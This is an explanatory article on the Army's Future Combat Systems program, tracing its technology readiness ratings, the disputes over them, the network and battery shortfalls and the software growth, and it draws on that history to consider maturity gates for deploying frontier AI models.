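# Readiness Gates for Frontier AI: Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems

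## What was Future Combat Systems, and what is a maturity gate?

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was a United States Army program to equip whole brigades with new armored vehicles, ground robots, drones and sensors, joined by one wireless network. The program entered full development in May 2003, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. FCS was the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned, according to *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned from the nonprofit research institute RAND after the cancellation.

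Weapon programs of this size are supposed to pass a maturity gate before full development begins. A maturity gate is a decision point where a project may proceed only with evidence that its technology has reached a set level. AI developers might use a similar gate to decide when to deploy their most capable models. FCS is a good case for studying this idea because Congress required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to report on the program every year.

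### Information in place of armor

The idea for FCS came out of Army war games in the 1990s. Heavy armor protects the crews of tanks such as the Abrams but makes the tanks slow to move across the world. After the Army played only a small part in the Kosovo campaign, its chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, committed it in October 1999 to a lighter force that could deploy quickly. The new vehicles were to weigh about 20 tons so that each would fit in a C-130 transport plane. RAND found that the Army treated the weight limit and the C-130 fit as the only requirements it would not compromise on.

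A 20-ton vehicle cannot carry a tank's armor, so its crew needs other ways to survive. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) describes the Army's answer as layers of protection. The crew would detect the enemy before the enemy could fire. If the enemy fired anyway, an active protection system (sensors and small interceptors on the vehicle) would destroy the incoming round. Armor would have to stop only what got through. The Army's slogan for this way of fighting was "see first, understand first, act first, and finish decisively."

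The Army described the result as a system of systems, meaning separate systems meant to be connected so that together they could do what none could do alone. Without the network and the sensors, an FCS vehicle would be only a lightly armored vehicle.

At its fullest, the plan had 18 systems plus the network. Eight were manned vehicles on a common chassis: a tank-like combat vehicle, an infantry carrier, a cannon, a mortar, and vehicles for command, reconnaissance, medical care and recovery. Four were classes of drone, ranging from one that a platoon could carry to an unmanned helicopter for the whole brigade. Three were ground robots: a small one for scouting, a 2.5-ton one for hauling supplies or clearing mines, and a larger armed one. The rest were unattended sensors, a missile launcher in a container and a set of networked munitions.

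The number of systems changed three times. The Army deferred five in 2003 for lack of money: the recovery vehicle, the two middle classes of drone, the large armed robot and the networked munitions. That left 13, or 14 if the light armed robot was counted separately from the supply robot whose chassis it used. In July 2004 the Army announced it would restore all 18. In 2007 it dropped the two drones and the large armed robot again and moved the munitions out of the program, leaving the 14 systems that most later accounts describe.

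The Army also managed FCS in an unusual way, through a lead systems integrator, a contractor that runs a whole program for the government. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the early phase, and in May 2000 it gave four industry teams $10 million each to produce competing designs. Boeing led one team and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) led another. In March 2002 DARPA and the Army chose a merged Boeing and SAIC team as the integrator. According to GAO, the integrator helped write the requirements, worked on the design and selected the major subcontractors, while the Army kept final approval over the integrator's subcontracting plans. Boeing was also a supplier, developing two important pieces of the software. Army officials told GAO that the service lacked the resources and flexibility to field something so complex on the chief of staff's timeline through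 its traditional process.

### The nine readiness levels

Pentagon officials judge the maturity of a technology with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9. A NASA researcher devised the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974. Formal definitions followed in 1989, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). The Pentagon adopted readiness assessments in the 1990s, and other agencies and several industries, including oil and gas, now use them too.

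The National Academies had applied the scale to robots before FCS entered full development. Their 2002 report, *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, describes four hypothetical robots of increasing ability, named Searcher, Donkey, Wingman and Hunter-Killer, and uses them as a basis for estimating TRLs. Its chapter *Autonomous Behavior Technologies* covers perception, navigation, planning and learning, all of which depend on software.

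The Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle (SUGV), an FCS robot, shows what the levels mean in practice. It weighed 29 pounds, and a single soldier steered it with a video game controller to look inside buildings, tunnels and sewers before anyone went in. Boeing and SAIC picked iRobot to develop it in 2003, and iRobot based the design on its existing PackBot robot, according to Defense Industry Daily's *BCTM/E-IBCT*. GAO's 2009 list of the program's critical technologies does not include the robot itself, so the examples in the right-hand column illustrate the definitions and are not official scores.

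| TRL | What developers have shown | What that would mean for the SUGV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, observed and reported | Published research on how a small machine can climb a step |
| 2 | A concept or application | A paper design for a robot that scouts buildings |
| 3 | Proof of the critical function, by analysis and experiment | Laboratory tests of the climbing mechanism alone, compared with predictions |
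| 4 | Components that work together in a laboratory | Motors, camera and radio wired together on a bench |
| 5 | Components that work together in a relevant environment | The same functions under simulated field conditions, in a rig that need not fit inside the robot |
| 6 | A model or prototype that works in a relevant environment | A robot of nearly the right size and weight, driven through a mock building |
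| 7 | A prototype that works in an operational environment | A robot at or near its planned design, in soldiers' hands in the field |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by test | The final robot, meeting its specifications across the expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system, proven in real missions | Successful use in war |

Because the SUGV grew out of an existing machine, its developers did not have to start at the bottom of the TRL scale, but they still needed prototypes. *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, the Pentagon test office's summary for fiscal 2004, projected that the first FCS ground robot prototypes would be available for testing in fiscal 2008 or 2009. In 2010 soldiers tried the SUGV in a field test and said they would take it to war as it was. In 2011 the Army approved 48 of them for a brigade in Afghanistan. Reports of success from those missions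 would be the evidence for TRL 9.

### Levels 5, 6 and 7

Most arguments about whether a program is ready concern the three middle levels, which are easy to confuse. The levels differ in what engineers test and where they test it.

At TRL 5, the object tested is a breadboard, an assembly of parts that functions like the product. It doesn't necessarily have the right form or fit, meaning the size, weight, materials and shape it would need to go where it will be used. The test takes place in a relevant environment, usually a laboratory, that reproduces the important features of real use.

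Like TRL 5, TRL 6 requires testing in a relevant environment, but engineers now need a model or prototype very close to the final form, fit and function. The definition that GAO reproduces allows the test to take place in a high-fidelity laboratory or a simulated operational setting, so a technology can reach TRL 6 without anyone having used it in the field.

At TRL 7, the prototype also has to work in an operational environment, such as an aircraft, a vehicle or the ground where soldiers would use it, and together with the other key equipment around it. The SUGV's 2010 field test revealed a fault that a test of the robot alone would have missed. The robot helped soldiers find explosive devices and opposing forces, but it could not send its images over the brigade's network because the testers had trouble connecting its gateway to the network equipment.

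The word "relevant" leaves room for judgment. In its guide, GAO tells assessors to derive the relevant environment from the aspects of real use that put the technology at risk, but someone has to decide which aspects those are. The Army required the SUGV to run for six hours between battery changes at temperatures from minus 25 to 120 degrees, and to survive storage at 60 below zero. At its design review in October 2008, the robot could run for 5.4 hours at best, and storage at 60 below broke down its motor lubricant and made its battery useless. Testers who counted only stairs and rubble as relevant would have judged the robot much more favorably than testers who also counted the cold.

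Officials have also disagreed about which level is high enough. Pentagon policy at the time of FCS required at least a demonstration in a relevant environment (TRL 6) and preferred one in an operational environment (TRL 7). GAO held that reaching TRL 7 before starting product development was the best practice. Army engineers argued that any work beyond TRL 6 is system integration, not technology development. GAO replied that leading commercial firms count adapting a technology to the space, weight and power limits of its intended setting as part of developing it. The choice of level determines whether that adaptation must be finished before the gate or can be left until after it.

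There is one recognized exception. Where testing in the real environment is impractical, as it often is for spacecraft, GAO accepts TRL 6.

### How assessors arrive at a rating

Officials rate only a weapon's critical technologies. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its requirements within its cost and schedule. By January 2009, FCS had 44 critical technologies, including software-defined radios, lightweight armor, mine detection and algorithms for combining data from many sensors.

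The formal review is a technology readiness assessment, which GAO divides into five steps. Officials plan the assessment and choose a team; the team identifies the critical technologies, rates them, and writes a report; and decision makers use the findings. Selecting the technologies matters as much as rating them, because a technology left off the list is never rated. GAO therefore wants the team to work from a breakdown of the whole system and to record why it included some technologies and excluded others.

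Before rating anything, the team and the program manager agree on what evidence would be enough for each level. The team then examines test reports, drawings and analyses, and interviews the officials who ran the tests. For TRL 6, it would want laboratory results from a prototype near the planned performance, weight and volume, and an account of who ran the tests, how the test setting differed from real use and what went wrong. The team asks for more evidence if it has too little, and can decline to give a rating if the test was too unrealistic to support one. If the team and the manager cannot agree, the report includes both views and the evidence for each.

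When a program has too many technologies to track individually, teams may group similar ones. Each group takes the rating of its least mature member, because an average would hide the technology most likely to cause trouble. For example, a group of nine radios at TRL 7 and one at TRL 4 is rated TRL 4.

An independent review team of outside experts checks the ratings a program gives itself. In May 2009, the FCS program office rated the engine of its smallest drone at TRL 6. The independent team rated it at TRL 5 because it judged that the engine hadn't been tested enough to justify the higher rating, according to RAND.

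According to GAO, a rating measures how far engineers have demonstrated a technology on a given date. It does not measure the project's risk or predict whether the finished system will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals.

### Milestone B and the knowledge points

The Pentagon's main maturity gate is Milestone B, the decision that lets a weapon program enter full development. A senior board reviews the program, and the Pentagon's top acquisition official approves it, sends it back or attaches conditions. Before this point the government mostly pays for research and competing designs, and afterwards it pays to engineer a particular product that it expects to buy. A later decision, Milestone C, lets a program begin production in small numbers. FCS was approved at Milestone B on May 17, 2003, when most of its critical technologies were still below TRL 6. The estimated cost at the time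 was $77.8 billion in 2003 dollars to develop the systems and equip 15 brigades.

Failing at the gate does not have to end a project. If a technology is not ready, GAO says managers can substitute a mature alternative, ask the users to relax the requirement, or keep working on the technology and come back later.

Milestones mark the dates on which officials make decisions. GAO judges programs by a separate standard, three "knowledge points" that describe what managers ought to have established by then:

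- **Knowledge point 1**, at the start of development: the available technology, money and time match the requirements.
- **Knowledge point 2**, midway between the start of development and production: the design performs as expected.
- **Knowledge point 3**, at the start of production: the manufacturer can meet its targets for cost, schedule and quality.

These would have fallen in 2003, 2008 and 2013 on the FCS schedule. A program can pass a milestone without reaching the matching knowledge point, because an official can approve it whatever the state of the evidence. A maturity gate is meant to prevent this by making approval depend on the evidence.

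### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes as developers release stronger models. People can use a general-purpose model for many unrelated tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions or operating other programs, including tasks its developer did not plan for.

Deployment means putting a model to use. A developer may deploy the same model several times, first to its own staff, then to selected customers, and then to the public. A gate could come before any of these deployments.

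At Milestone B, Pentagon officials decide whether to start building a product, whereas an AI developer at the point of deployment already has a working model and must decide who may use it, and for what. People running a similar gate for frontier models would still face the questions that FCS assessors faced. They would have to choose whether to rate the model's abilities, the safeguards around it, or both, and decide what counts as a relevant environment for something that people may use almost anywhere. Someone would also have to check the developer's own ratings, and someone would need the authority to hold the model back.

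## How immature were the program's technologies?

When the Pentagon approved FCS for full development in May 2003, about four in five of its critical technologies had not reached TRL 6, the level at which a prototype works in a relevant environment. The Army expected all of them to reach TRL 6 by 2006. In January 2009, a few months before the cancellation, the Army still rated four below that level, and outside reviewers that year counted eight.

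GAO published the ratings below in its 2009 report, using Army data. The last two columns are arithmetic on its counts.

| Date | TRL 7 or above | TRL 6 | TRL 5 or below | Total | Share at TRL 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of development, 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 52 | 19% |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 46 | 76% |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 44 | 73% |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 44 | 91% |

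Much of this improvement was real, but it came later than the Army had forecast. In 2003 the Army predicted that 87 percent of the technologies would reach TRL 6 by 2005. By April 2005 it expected only 31 percent to do so that year, according to GAO's 2006 report. In September 2006 it predicted 80 percent by 2007, but the actual figure was 73 percent. In each new forecast, the Army still expected nearly all of the technologies to reach TRL 6 by 2009, when the preliminary design review was due.

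The Army's plans for TRL 7 were even more ambitious. As of January 2009, it expected six technologies to reach that level by 2011 and all 44 by the production decision in 2013, so 38 would have to reach it in the last two years.

In its 2008 report, GAO wrote that discovery is unpredictable by nature, so a program should finish it before starting to develop a product. GAO did not fault the Army for the slow pace itself.

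### TRL 6 or TRL 7 at the start

GAO and the Pentagon both wanted technologies to reach TRL 7. RAND explains that the Pentagon expected every critical technology to do so by Milestone C, one phase later than GAO did.

GAO drew its standard from studies of leading commercial firms and successful weapon programs. Managers of successful products developed the technologies first, separately from the product. If engineers are still inventing a part while others design the vehicle around it, a delay in the part delays the design and then production. Engineers then find the worst problems in late tests and scramble to fix them when repairs cost most, which private industry calls "late-cycle churn."

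The 120-millimeter cannon for the tank-like FCS vehicle shows how much work can remain after TRL 6. By 2006 the lightweight gun had reached that level, but engineers had fired it only from a fixed stand on the ground. They planned to test it in a turret in fiscal 2007 and on a vehicle in fiscal 2009. Until those tests, program officials could not be certain that the turret and the light vehicle would withstand the blast. Army engineers regarded such work as integration and stopped tracking a technology's progress once it reached TRL 6, so the ratings could not measure how well the remaining work was going.

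The Army defended the lower standard by arguing that a TRL 6 demonstration builds confidence that a concept is technically feasible. Demonstrating the technologies at TRL 7 would also have been difficult in 2003, because the vehicles that would have to carry the prototypes existed only as design concepts. In Senate testimony in 2005, GAO proposed moving the unready technologies out of the program and into separate demonstration projects until a later stage could use them.

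Even a TRL 7 rating did not settle whether a technology would work within FCS. The Army gave that rating to a guided artillery shell called Excalibur because existing howitzers were already firing it, but according to Army reports, the shell might not be fully compatible with the new FCS cannon.

By the time of RAND's 2012 report, federal law required TRL 6 at Milestone B, with a waiver for critical national security needs. FCS would have needed that waiver for most of its listed technologies. According to GAO's 2009 report, none of the listed technologies met GAO's own standard for readiness.

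### Why the counts differ

RAND reports different numbers for the same starting point. In 2003, after the lead systems integrator and an Army team had surveyed more than 700 technologies, the Army's program office identified 31 critical ones, only seven of which were at TRL 6. GAO's own 2006 report gives a third count of 32 technologies, with seven at TRL 6 and one higher.

The counts differ mostly because the sources group the technologies differently. The 2003 list had 31 broad areas, but GAO counted 32 technologies because one area contained two with different ratings. In 2004 the program divided the areas into 55 narrower technologies to manage their risks better. Later documents list 54 because officials began counting two closely related data-exchange technologies as one. GAO's figure of 52 for 2003 appears to apply this finer list to the earlier date, although GAO does not explain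 it. The choice of count makes little difference to the share that was ready, which was 23 percent on RAND's count, 25 percent on GAO's early count and 19 percent on its later one.

The program then cut the list to 44 by removing ten technologies in meetings between November 2005 and May 2007. According to RAND, some lacked the government standards they depended on, some would have cost too much, weighed too much, or needed too much space or power, and some no longer affected any of the program's main performance requirements. RAND considers such changes normal for a program built on new ideas, since engineers learn which technologies matter only as they develop them.

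Still, splitting and cutting a list can change its score without any change in the technology. Combat identification, the ability to tell friend from foe, is the clearest case in RAND's table of independent ratings. In 2004 the area had five parts:

- Helicopters and drones identifying ground forces: TRL 6
- Ground vehicles identifying each other: TRL 6
- Fixed-wing aircraft identifying ground forces: TRL 4
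- Ground forces identifying aircraft: TRL 3
- Vehicles identifying individual soldiers: TRL 4

GAO scores a group of technologies by its least mature member, so the whole area would have scored TRL 3. Counted separately, two of the five parts were ready. The program later removed the three immature parts, and in 2009 the remaining two were at TRL 6, the same level as five years earlier.

Across the whole program, officials removed ten technologies, nine of which were below TRL 6 when last rated. In 2009 reviewers put 36 of the remaining 44, or 82 percent, at TRL 6. Had the ten stayed on the list at their last ratings, the share would have been 37 of 54, or 69 percent, though engineers might have improved some of the ten in the meantime. Most of the rise in the share at TRL 6 came from higher ratings rather than removals. Among the 44 technologies that stayed, the number at TRL 6 went from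 12 in 2004 to 36 in 2009.

Dropping technologies could also lower the score. GAO found that some of those the Army had dropped by 2007 were close to full maturity, and that losing them helped offset that year's progress on others.

### The program's ratings and the reviewers' ratings

GAO's table uses the Army's own figures for 2006 onward, while RAND's figures come from the independent review teams, which assessed the program on a different schedule. The Army made its 2007 ratings without independent review, and in March 2009 GAO reported that 13 of the 37 technologies the Army placed at TRL 6 still lacked outside validation.

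In 2009 the reviewers rated eight technologies at TRL 5, though according to RAND the program had rated all eight at TRL 6 the year before. The eight were two radios, two pieces of the mobile network, a security measure for the radio signals, software to keep aircraft and artillery fire apart, software to help crews recognize ground targets, and the engine of the smallest drone.

GAO's list of individual ratings does not quite match this account, because it shows that the Army itself had rated four of the eight at TRL 5 by the end of 2008: the two network technologies, the airspace software and the drone engine. The network ratings are easy to reconcile. The Army claimed TRL 6, reviewers asked in 2008 for a stronger justification, and the Army's next list put both technologies at TRL 5. The airspace software and the engine are harder to explain, because GAO shows the Army rating both at TRL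 5 in 2007 as well as 2008. RAND's notes place those two disagreements in the May 2009 review, so the program may have raised its ratings that spring. Depending on the date, the program and its reviewers disagreed on between four and eight of the 44 technologies, and the program gave the higher rating in every case. According to the reviewers' briefings, the program office eventually accepted all of their ratings.

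A disagreement over a rating did not always mean that the technology was immature. In 2007, reviewers lowered the rating of the guidance system for a precision tank round. After the Army sent them more information, they agreed that the system had reached TRL 6.

The reviewers' ratings are better evidence than the program's, but they also have limits. The review teams worked from data supplied by the program office and the lead systems integrator. People RAND interviewed said the program was sometimes unsure what the reviewers expected a technology to show for a given level. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had found that review teams across the department often lacked the independence or expertise to be useful. RAND suggests adding experienced practitioners who would agree with the program on the evidence required for each level before an assessment starts.

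### Why some ratings fell

The Army lowered its ratings of seven technologies between 2003 and 2007, although a technology does not normally become less developed. Five of the seven were still below their earlier ratings in 2007. RAND found four drops in the independent ratings, all between 2004 and 2005, and the reviewers' briefing gave no particular reason for three of them.

The rating of the active protection system fell because the program changed designs. It had planned to use a system from the Army's tank research center, which by the center's count had defeated incoming munitions in nearly 100 demonstrations. That system took up roof space that other equipment needed. The program chose a less developed design that the Army thought would meet more of its requirements, and reviewers cut the rating from TRL 6 to 4.5. (Reviewers sometimes gave half-levels, which the scale does not define.)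 The Army's own 2006 list still showed TRL 6, based on the abandoned design. The Army corrected the rating to TRL 5 the following year.

Other ratings changed because officials redefined the technology. The Army first rated the airspace software TRL 6, when its job was to keep aircraft from colliding. The rating dropped to TRL 5 after the Army expanded the definition to include artillery fire. The Army also lowered two ratings for a communications network after the separate program developing it ran into technical trouble and had to restructure.

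A narrower definition instead raised the rating of the active protection system, which returned to TRL 6 after a demonstration in late 2008. That demonstration included only the short-range version. The Army had postponed the demonstration against longer-range threats, such as antitank missiles, until 2011 or 2012.

The lightweight armor's TRL 6 rating also covered only part of its development. The 2009 list had one entry for armor, marked as ready, but the Army was developing the armor in four phases. The rating applied only to the first, which the Army planned to use only on prototypes. The second phase was not due to reach even TRL 5 until fiscal 2011, and Army engineers did not believe it would meet the weight requirement. The version for the first production vehicles was due to reach TRL 6 in 2012.

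GAO counted eight technologies that were no more mature in 2007 than at the start of development. One was the software for managing how messages moved across the network, which was essential because the force relied on information in place of heavy armor.

### A battery that lasted two minutes

RAND's account of the vehicle battery shows what a readiness level can leave out. The Army wanted its vehicles to keep "silent watch," running their sensors, radios and protection system on stored power with the main engine off to avoid giving off heat and noise. The minimum requirement was eight hours, and the goal was 12. The equipment would draw 50 to 70 kilowatts.

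The battery also had to supply 180 kilowatts for 20 seconds to help the vehicle accelerate. Silent watch took less power but for far longer, so it needed much more stored energy (power multiplied by time) than acceleration did.

| Requirement | Power | Time | Energy needed | What the vehicle's battery could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 180 kW | 20 seconds | 1 kWh | Meet it |
| Silent watch, minimum | 50 to 70 kW | 8 hours | 400 to 560 kWh | Last about 2 minutes |
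| Silent watch, goal | 50 to 70 kW | 12 hours | 600 to 840 kWh | Last about 2 minutes |

The battery pack that fit in the vehicle held 5 kilowatt-hours, of which about 2 were usable. At 60 kilowatts, the usable energy would last two minutes. RAND also gives a range of two to five minutes, and the pack would last about five if the crew could drain it completely. The minimum requirement was at least 200 times the usable energy. An Army program increased the energy the batteries stored for their size by 14 percent. RAND reports that a battery meeting both requirements would have been at least seven times heavier and bulkier than the vehicle allowed.

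Nevertheless, the 2003 assessment rated the technology at TRL 5. It stated that lithium-ion batteries would meet the silent watch requirement while saving weight and space, and it cited a 30-kilowatt-hour pack from an earlier DARPA research program. Engineers had tested that pack in a laboratory that reproduced a combat vehicle's electrical system. RAND could not establish which pack the assessors meant, but it found one of that capacity that weighed 270 kilograms and took up 500 liters, when the vehicle could accommodate only 193 kilograms and 126 liters. Even if the crew could use all 30 kilowatt-hours, such a pack would have run the equipment for only about half an hour.

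The size of the test pack did not rule out TRL 5, but it would have mattered at TRL 6, where form and fit count as well as function. The Army expected the battery technology to reach TRL 6 in fiscal 2003, but later moved the date to fiscal 2008. Reviewers lowered its rating to 4.5 in 2005 and raised it to TRL 6 in 2009. Whether the 2009 rating was right depends on which function the reviewers had in mind. A pack that fit the vehicle and delivered the burst for acceleration could reasonably count as a working prototype, but the same pack fell far short of eight hours of silent watch. The reviewers did not mention the two-minute limit in any of the assessments.

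Program officials gave RAND two explanations. Some said that few people knew lithium-ion batteries could not meet the silent watch requirement, and that the rating should have stayed lower if they had known. Others said the ratings themselves were inadequate because the method is "academic" and does not account for operational requirements.

Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for the 2003 rating than for the 2009 one. By March 2006 GAO was already listing silent watch, and its dependence on battery capacity, among the design challenges that the Army had to resolve for the manned vehicles. The officials who blamed the method explain the later rating better, but the method does not fully excuse it. A technology is critical only because the system needs it to meet a requirement, so an assessor who ignores the requirement overlooks the reason the technology is on the list.

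The program compared its technologies with its requirements in a separate analysis, which found in 2006 that about 20 percent of the program's 551 desired performance goals were beyond available technology. The results for the minimum requirements were better but still worrying. The Army's August 2006 ratings placed 76 percent of the program's critical technologies at TRL 6 or above. RAND recommends testing a technology at the scale the requirement demands, early enough that the Army can still change the requirement.

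## Why was joining the parts harder than building them?

By early 2009 most of the FCS technologies had worked as prototypes, but the Army had not shown that its network could connect a brigade. Engineers could test a gun or an engine by itself, but to test the network they needed radios, software and vehicles that other teams were still developing. They also needed this equipment in large numbers, because a network that works for 30 users may fail for 3,000.

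### Every radio is also a relay

An FCS brigade's vehicles, drones, sensors and soldiers would have formed a mobile ad hoc network, in which radios pass messages to one another while they move. Mobile phones instead send their signals to nearby towers connected to a wired network. Each radio in an ad hoc network carries other users' traffic as well as its own, so performance falls as radios join. GAO warned in its 2008 report on the FCS network that relayed traffic could eventually use up all the capacity, leaving none for a radio's own user.

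A simplified model shows why each user's share of a radio network's capacity shrinks as the network grows. In the model, radios are evenly spaced, each reaches only its neighbors, and messages go to random destinations. Radios that are far apart can transmit at the same time, so a network with more radios can carry more transmissions in total. But messages also have farther to travel, and a message that takes ten hops uses ten transmissions. The number of hops per message grows with the square root of the number of radios, so each user's share shrinks in proportion to one over that square root. Going from 30 radios to 5,000 would cut the share to about one-thirteenth. This figure is only a rough guide to the Army's design, in which drones could relay messages over longer distances and gateways linked smaller subnetworks.

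Engineers can calculate the most information a single radio link can carry. According to RAND, they had no theory that let them do this for mobile ad hoc networks. The routes and the strength of the links keep changing, and no central controller tracks the state of the whole network. Without a known limit, FCS engineers could not tell whether a poor test result came from a bad design or whether no design could do better. In 2006, three years after FCS entered full development, DARPA started a research program to find the limits.

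Networking specialists at a RAND conference concluded that the Army would have to design its network by trial and error, as FCS was doing, with no guarantee of a satisfactory result. Researchers still disagreed in 2012 about how much the lack of a theory for designing such networks held back practical work.

The Army also planned to put heavy traffic on this network. Its plan for one brigade had more than 5,000 nodes, or points on the network, on over 1,500 radio sets. The radios would use at least four waveforms, which are the signal formats that their software produces. The plan listed 3 million separate cases in which one node had to send information to another. Because traffic might exceed capacity, the network had to deliver the most important messages first. In July 2007 the Army and Boeing identified 23 risks in the network and rated seven of them high. They thought the network would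 probably fail to deliver the most valuable information on time.

The National Security Agency's encryption requirements made movement harder still, because a soldier or vehicle moving between subnetworks would have to shut down the radio, load a new key and restart it. RAND points out that this removed one of the main advantages of a mobile network.

### Thirty nodes

GAO reported that by March 2009 the Army had tested the network with only 30 nodes, though a brigade might need as many as 5,000. RAND uses a much smaller benchmark of 81 nodes, which it also describes as a full brigade.

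The two figures come from different plans. The Army planned more than 5,000 nodes for a complete FCS brigade. RAND took the 81-node criterion from a 2011 review of FCS's smaller replacement, which gave infantry brigades only a few of the original systems. RAND does not break down the 81, but the number probably covers only the main vehicle radios. The 30-node test reached 37 percent of the smaller target and 0.6 percent of the larger one. Even after the cancellation, the Army had demonstrated a network of only 29 nodes, all stationary.

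In 30-node tests of the vehicle radio in 2009 and 2010, testers had trouble setting up the network, data moved slowly and many messages did not get through. RAND judged that these results could not have justified raising four radio and network technologies above TRL 5, even in 2011.

The Army scheduled the first major demonstration of the whole network for fiscal 2012, at least a year after the critical design review and about a year before production. By then, engineers would have finished designing the manned vehicles. If the network performed worse than they had assumed, the Army would have had to add protection to finished designs or accept more danger to the crews.

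### Radios from other programs

FCS managers did not control the radios the network depended on. The Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS), a Pentagon program, was to build a family of radios that worked mostly through software, to link vehicles, aircraft, weapons, sensors and soldiers. A separate program, the Warfighter Information Network-Tactical (WIN-T), was to connect moving Army units with higher headquarters and the military's worldwide network. Each program had its own budget, schedule and requirements.

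At a design review in November 2008, the Army recognized significant gaps between what FCS required and what JTRS and WIN-T would provide. Army officials told GAO that the radios and waveforms would not fully meet FCS requirements until about 2017 or 2018, and only with extra money and successful development. But the Army planned to start producing the main FCS systems in 2013 and to have its first FCS units ready in 2015.

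The requirements did not match either. The temperature range set for the JTRS radios was inconsistent with the one for the FCS vehicles, and keeping the radios from overheating would have added size and weight to vehicles that already had trouble meeting their weight limit. FCS also required soldiers to steer small robots by radio, but JTRS had no matching requirement. An Army laboratory tested the radio for this in 2008 and concluded that, as FCS engineers had set it up, it did not seem ideal for the job. Both teams could therefore meet their own requirements and still produce equipment that worked badly together.

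People in the program told RAND that FCS struggled for its first two to three years even to learn the status of JTRS. The Army's requirements document named JTRS as the main radio, which discouraged engineers from studying less capable alternatives that might have been ready sooner. RAND recommends that a program fund its own alternative to any critical technology it gets from outside. This would have been expensive for FCS, but RAND argues that even a rough cost estimate is useful. If managers find they cannot afford a backup, they at least have a reason to check the outside technology thoroughly before depending on it.

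JTRS and WIN-T were two of many outside programs. The 2006 FCS contract listed 170, but RAND considered only 32 directly relevant to an FCS system or the network. Officials told RAND that the selection seemed arbitrary and that the Army had listed some programs to protect their funding. About 70 percent of the roughly 20 programs that RAND considered essential were still developing their products. The Army stated in its acquisition strategy that outside programs would let FCS meet its requirements sooner, with less cost and risk. RAND found that this was still unproven when FCS ended.

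### How much software?

The Army expected software to control about 95 percent of what FCS did, and more than three-quarters of the code was for the network. The estimates of how much code the program needed grew quickly:

| Date of estimate | Total lines of code | Effective lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | 33.7 million | 12.8 million |
| January 2006 | 63.8 million | 17.1 million |
| August 2007 | 95.1 million | 19.6 million |
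| Increase, 2003 to 2007 | 182% | 53% |

Total lines cover all the code that runs on the systems, including code that developers reuse from other military programs or buy commercially. Effective lines are an estimate of the programming work. Software engineers usually count new code in full and reused code only for the effort of adapting it.

The size of the FCS software depends on the date and the measure. RAND took its figure of 63 million lines of code from GAO's 2007 report, and it matches the January 2006 estimate of total lines. In March 2009 GAO reported a total of more than 100 million. Most of the growth was in code that took relatively little new programming. Between January 2006 and August 2007 the total rose by 31.3 million lines, but effective lines rose by only 2.5 million. Army officials said they had greatly underestimated the operating system software in 2003.

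The effective count is better for estimating programming costs. But reused code can still cause problems where it meets other code, so the total better indicates how much software had to work together. The Army believed the latest growth would not raise costs. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, projected at least $3 billion in additional development costs, partly because the software was difficult to integrate.

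Delays also spread from one software team to another. GAO examined five large software packages and found that their developers had received late, poorly defined or incomplete requirements. Developers of four of the five said late requirements had forced them to redo work or postpone functions to a later version. Some of those delays held up other packages.

When many systems interact, the whole can behave in ways nobody designed, and a small change to one component can have effects its developers cannot see. The program responded with a new kind of review that covered software across all the systems. According to RAND, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which worked with the program, judged this review far better than the program's other software reviews.

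### What happened when the Army removed a system

Because the FCS systems depended on each other, the Army could not remove one without affecting the rest. In January 2007 it stopped work on two drones, Class II and Class III, which were meant for different levels of the brigade. The Class II was meant to give a company its own images and mark targets for other weapons. The Army gave the job of marking targets to the Class I, a smaller drone for platoons that was supposed to weigh less than 15 pounds. The equipment for that job would have left less weight for fuel and cameras. The Class III was supposed to detect mines and relay radio messages, so cutting it also removed a possible relay from the network.

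The mine-clearing robot had a similar problem. It was a version of the 2.5-ton supply robot, meant to carry a mine detector from a separate program. The detector would use ground-penetrating radar to find mines so that the robot could mark and clear a lane for the vehicles behind it. But the detector lost its funding and never got it back, even though the robot showed enough promise that some officials recommended restoring the money in 2009. The Army cancelled the robot in January 2010.

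Some of these links are easy to miss. The active protection system protects only the vehicle that carries it, but it might still depend on the network. Its interceptors explode close to the vehicle and could injure soldiers nearby. RAND suggests that the system might need to warn them first, and it would have to send the warning over the network.

### Can a score measure integration?

TRLs rate technologies one at a time, so a program's technologies can have high ratings and still not work together. RAND suggests adding integration readiness levels (IRLs), which rate the connection between two components, or a system readiness level, which combines the ratings of components and connections. GAO's readiness guide lists both scales in an appendix.

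Like TRLs, IRLs run from 1 to 9. At IRL 1, engineers have identified the connection between two technologies. At IRL 3, the technologies are compatible, meaning they share a common language. At IRL 6, they can exchange information and structure it for its intended use. At IRL 7, engineers have tested the connection thoroughly enough to rely on it, and at IRL 9, it has worked in real missions.

Brian Sauser, a systems engineer, and colleagues proposed an index that combines the two kinds of rating. The calculation starts by dividing every TRL and IRL by 9, so that the highest possible value is 1. Each component then gets a score:

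**Component score = (its own TRL + the sum, over its links, of IRL × the other component's TRL) ÷ (number of links + 1)**

The calculation gives each component a perfect IRL with itself, so the component's own TRL counts toward its score. The system's composite score is the average of the component scores.

Suppose a made-up system has three parts: a radio at TRL 5, a vehicle at TRL 7 and software at TRL 6. The radio's link to the vehicle is at IRL 3, and its link to the software is at IRL 4. The vehicle and the software have no direct link.

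| Component | Sum | Divided by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 5/9 + (3/9 × 7/9) + (4/9 × 6/9) = 1.11 | 3 | 0.37 |
| Vehicle | 7/9 + (3/9 × 5/9) = 0.96 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Software | 6/9 + (4/9 × 5/9) = 0.91 | 2 | 0.46 |

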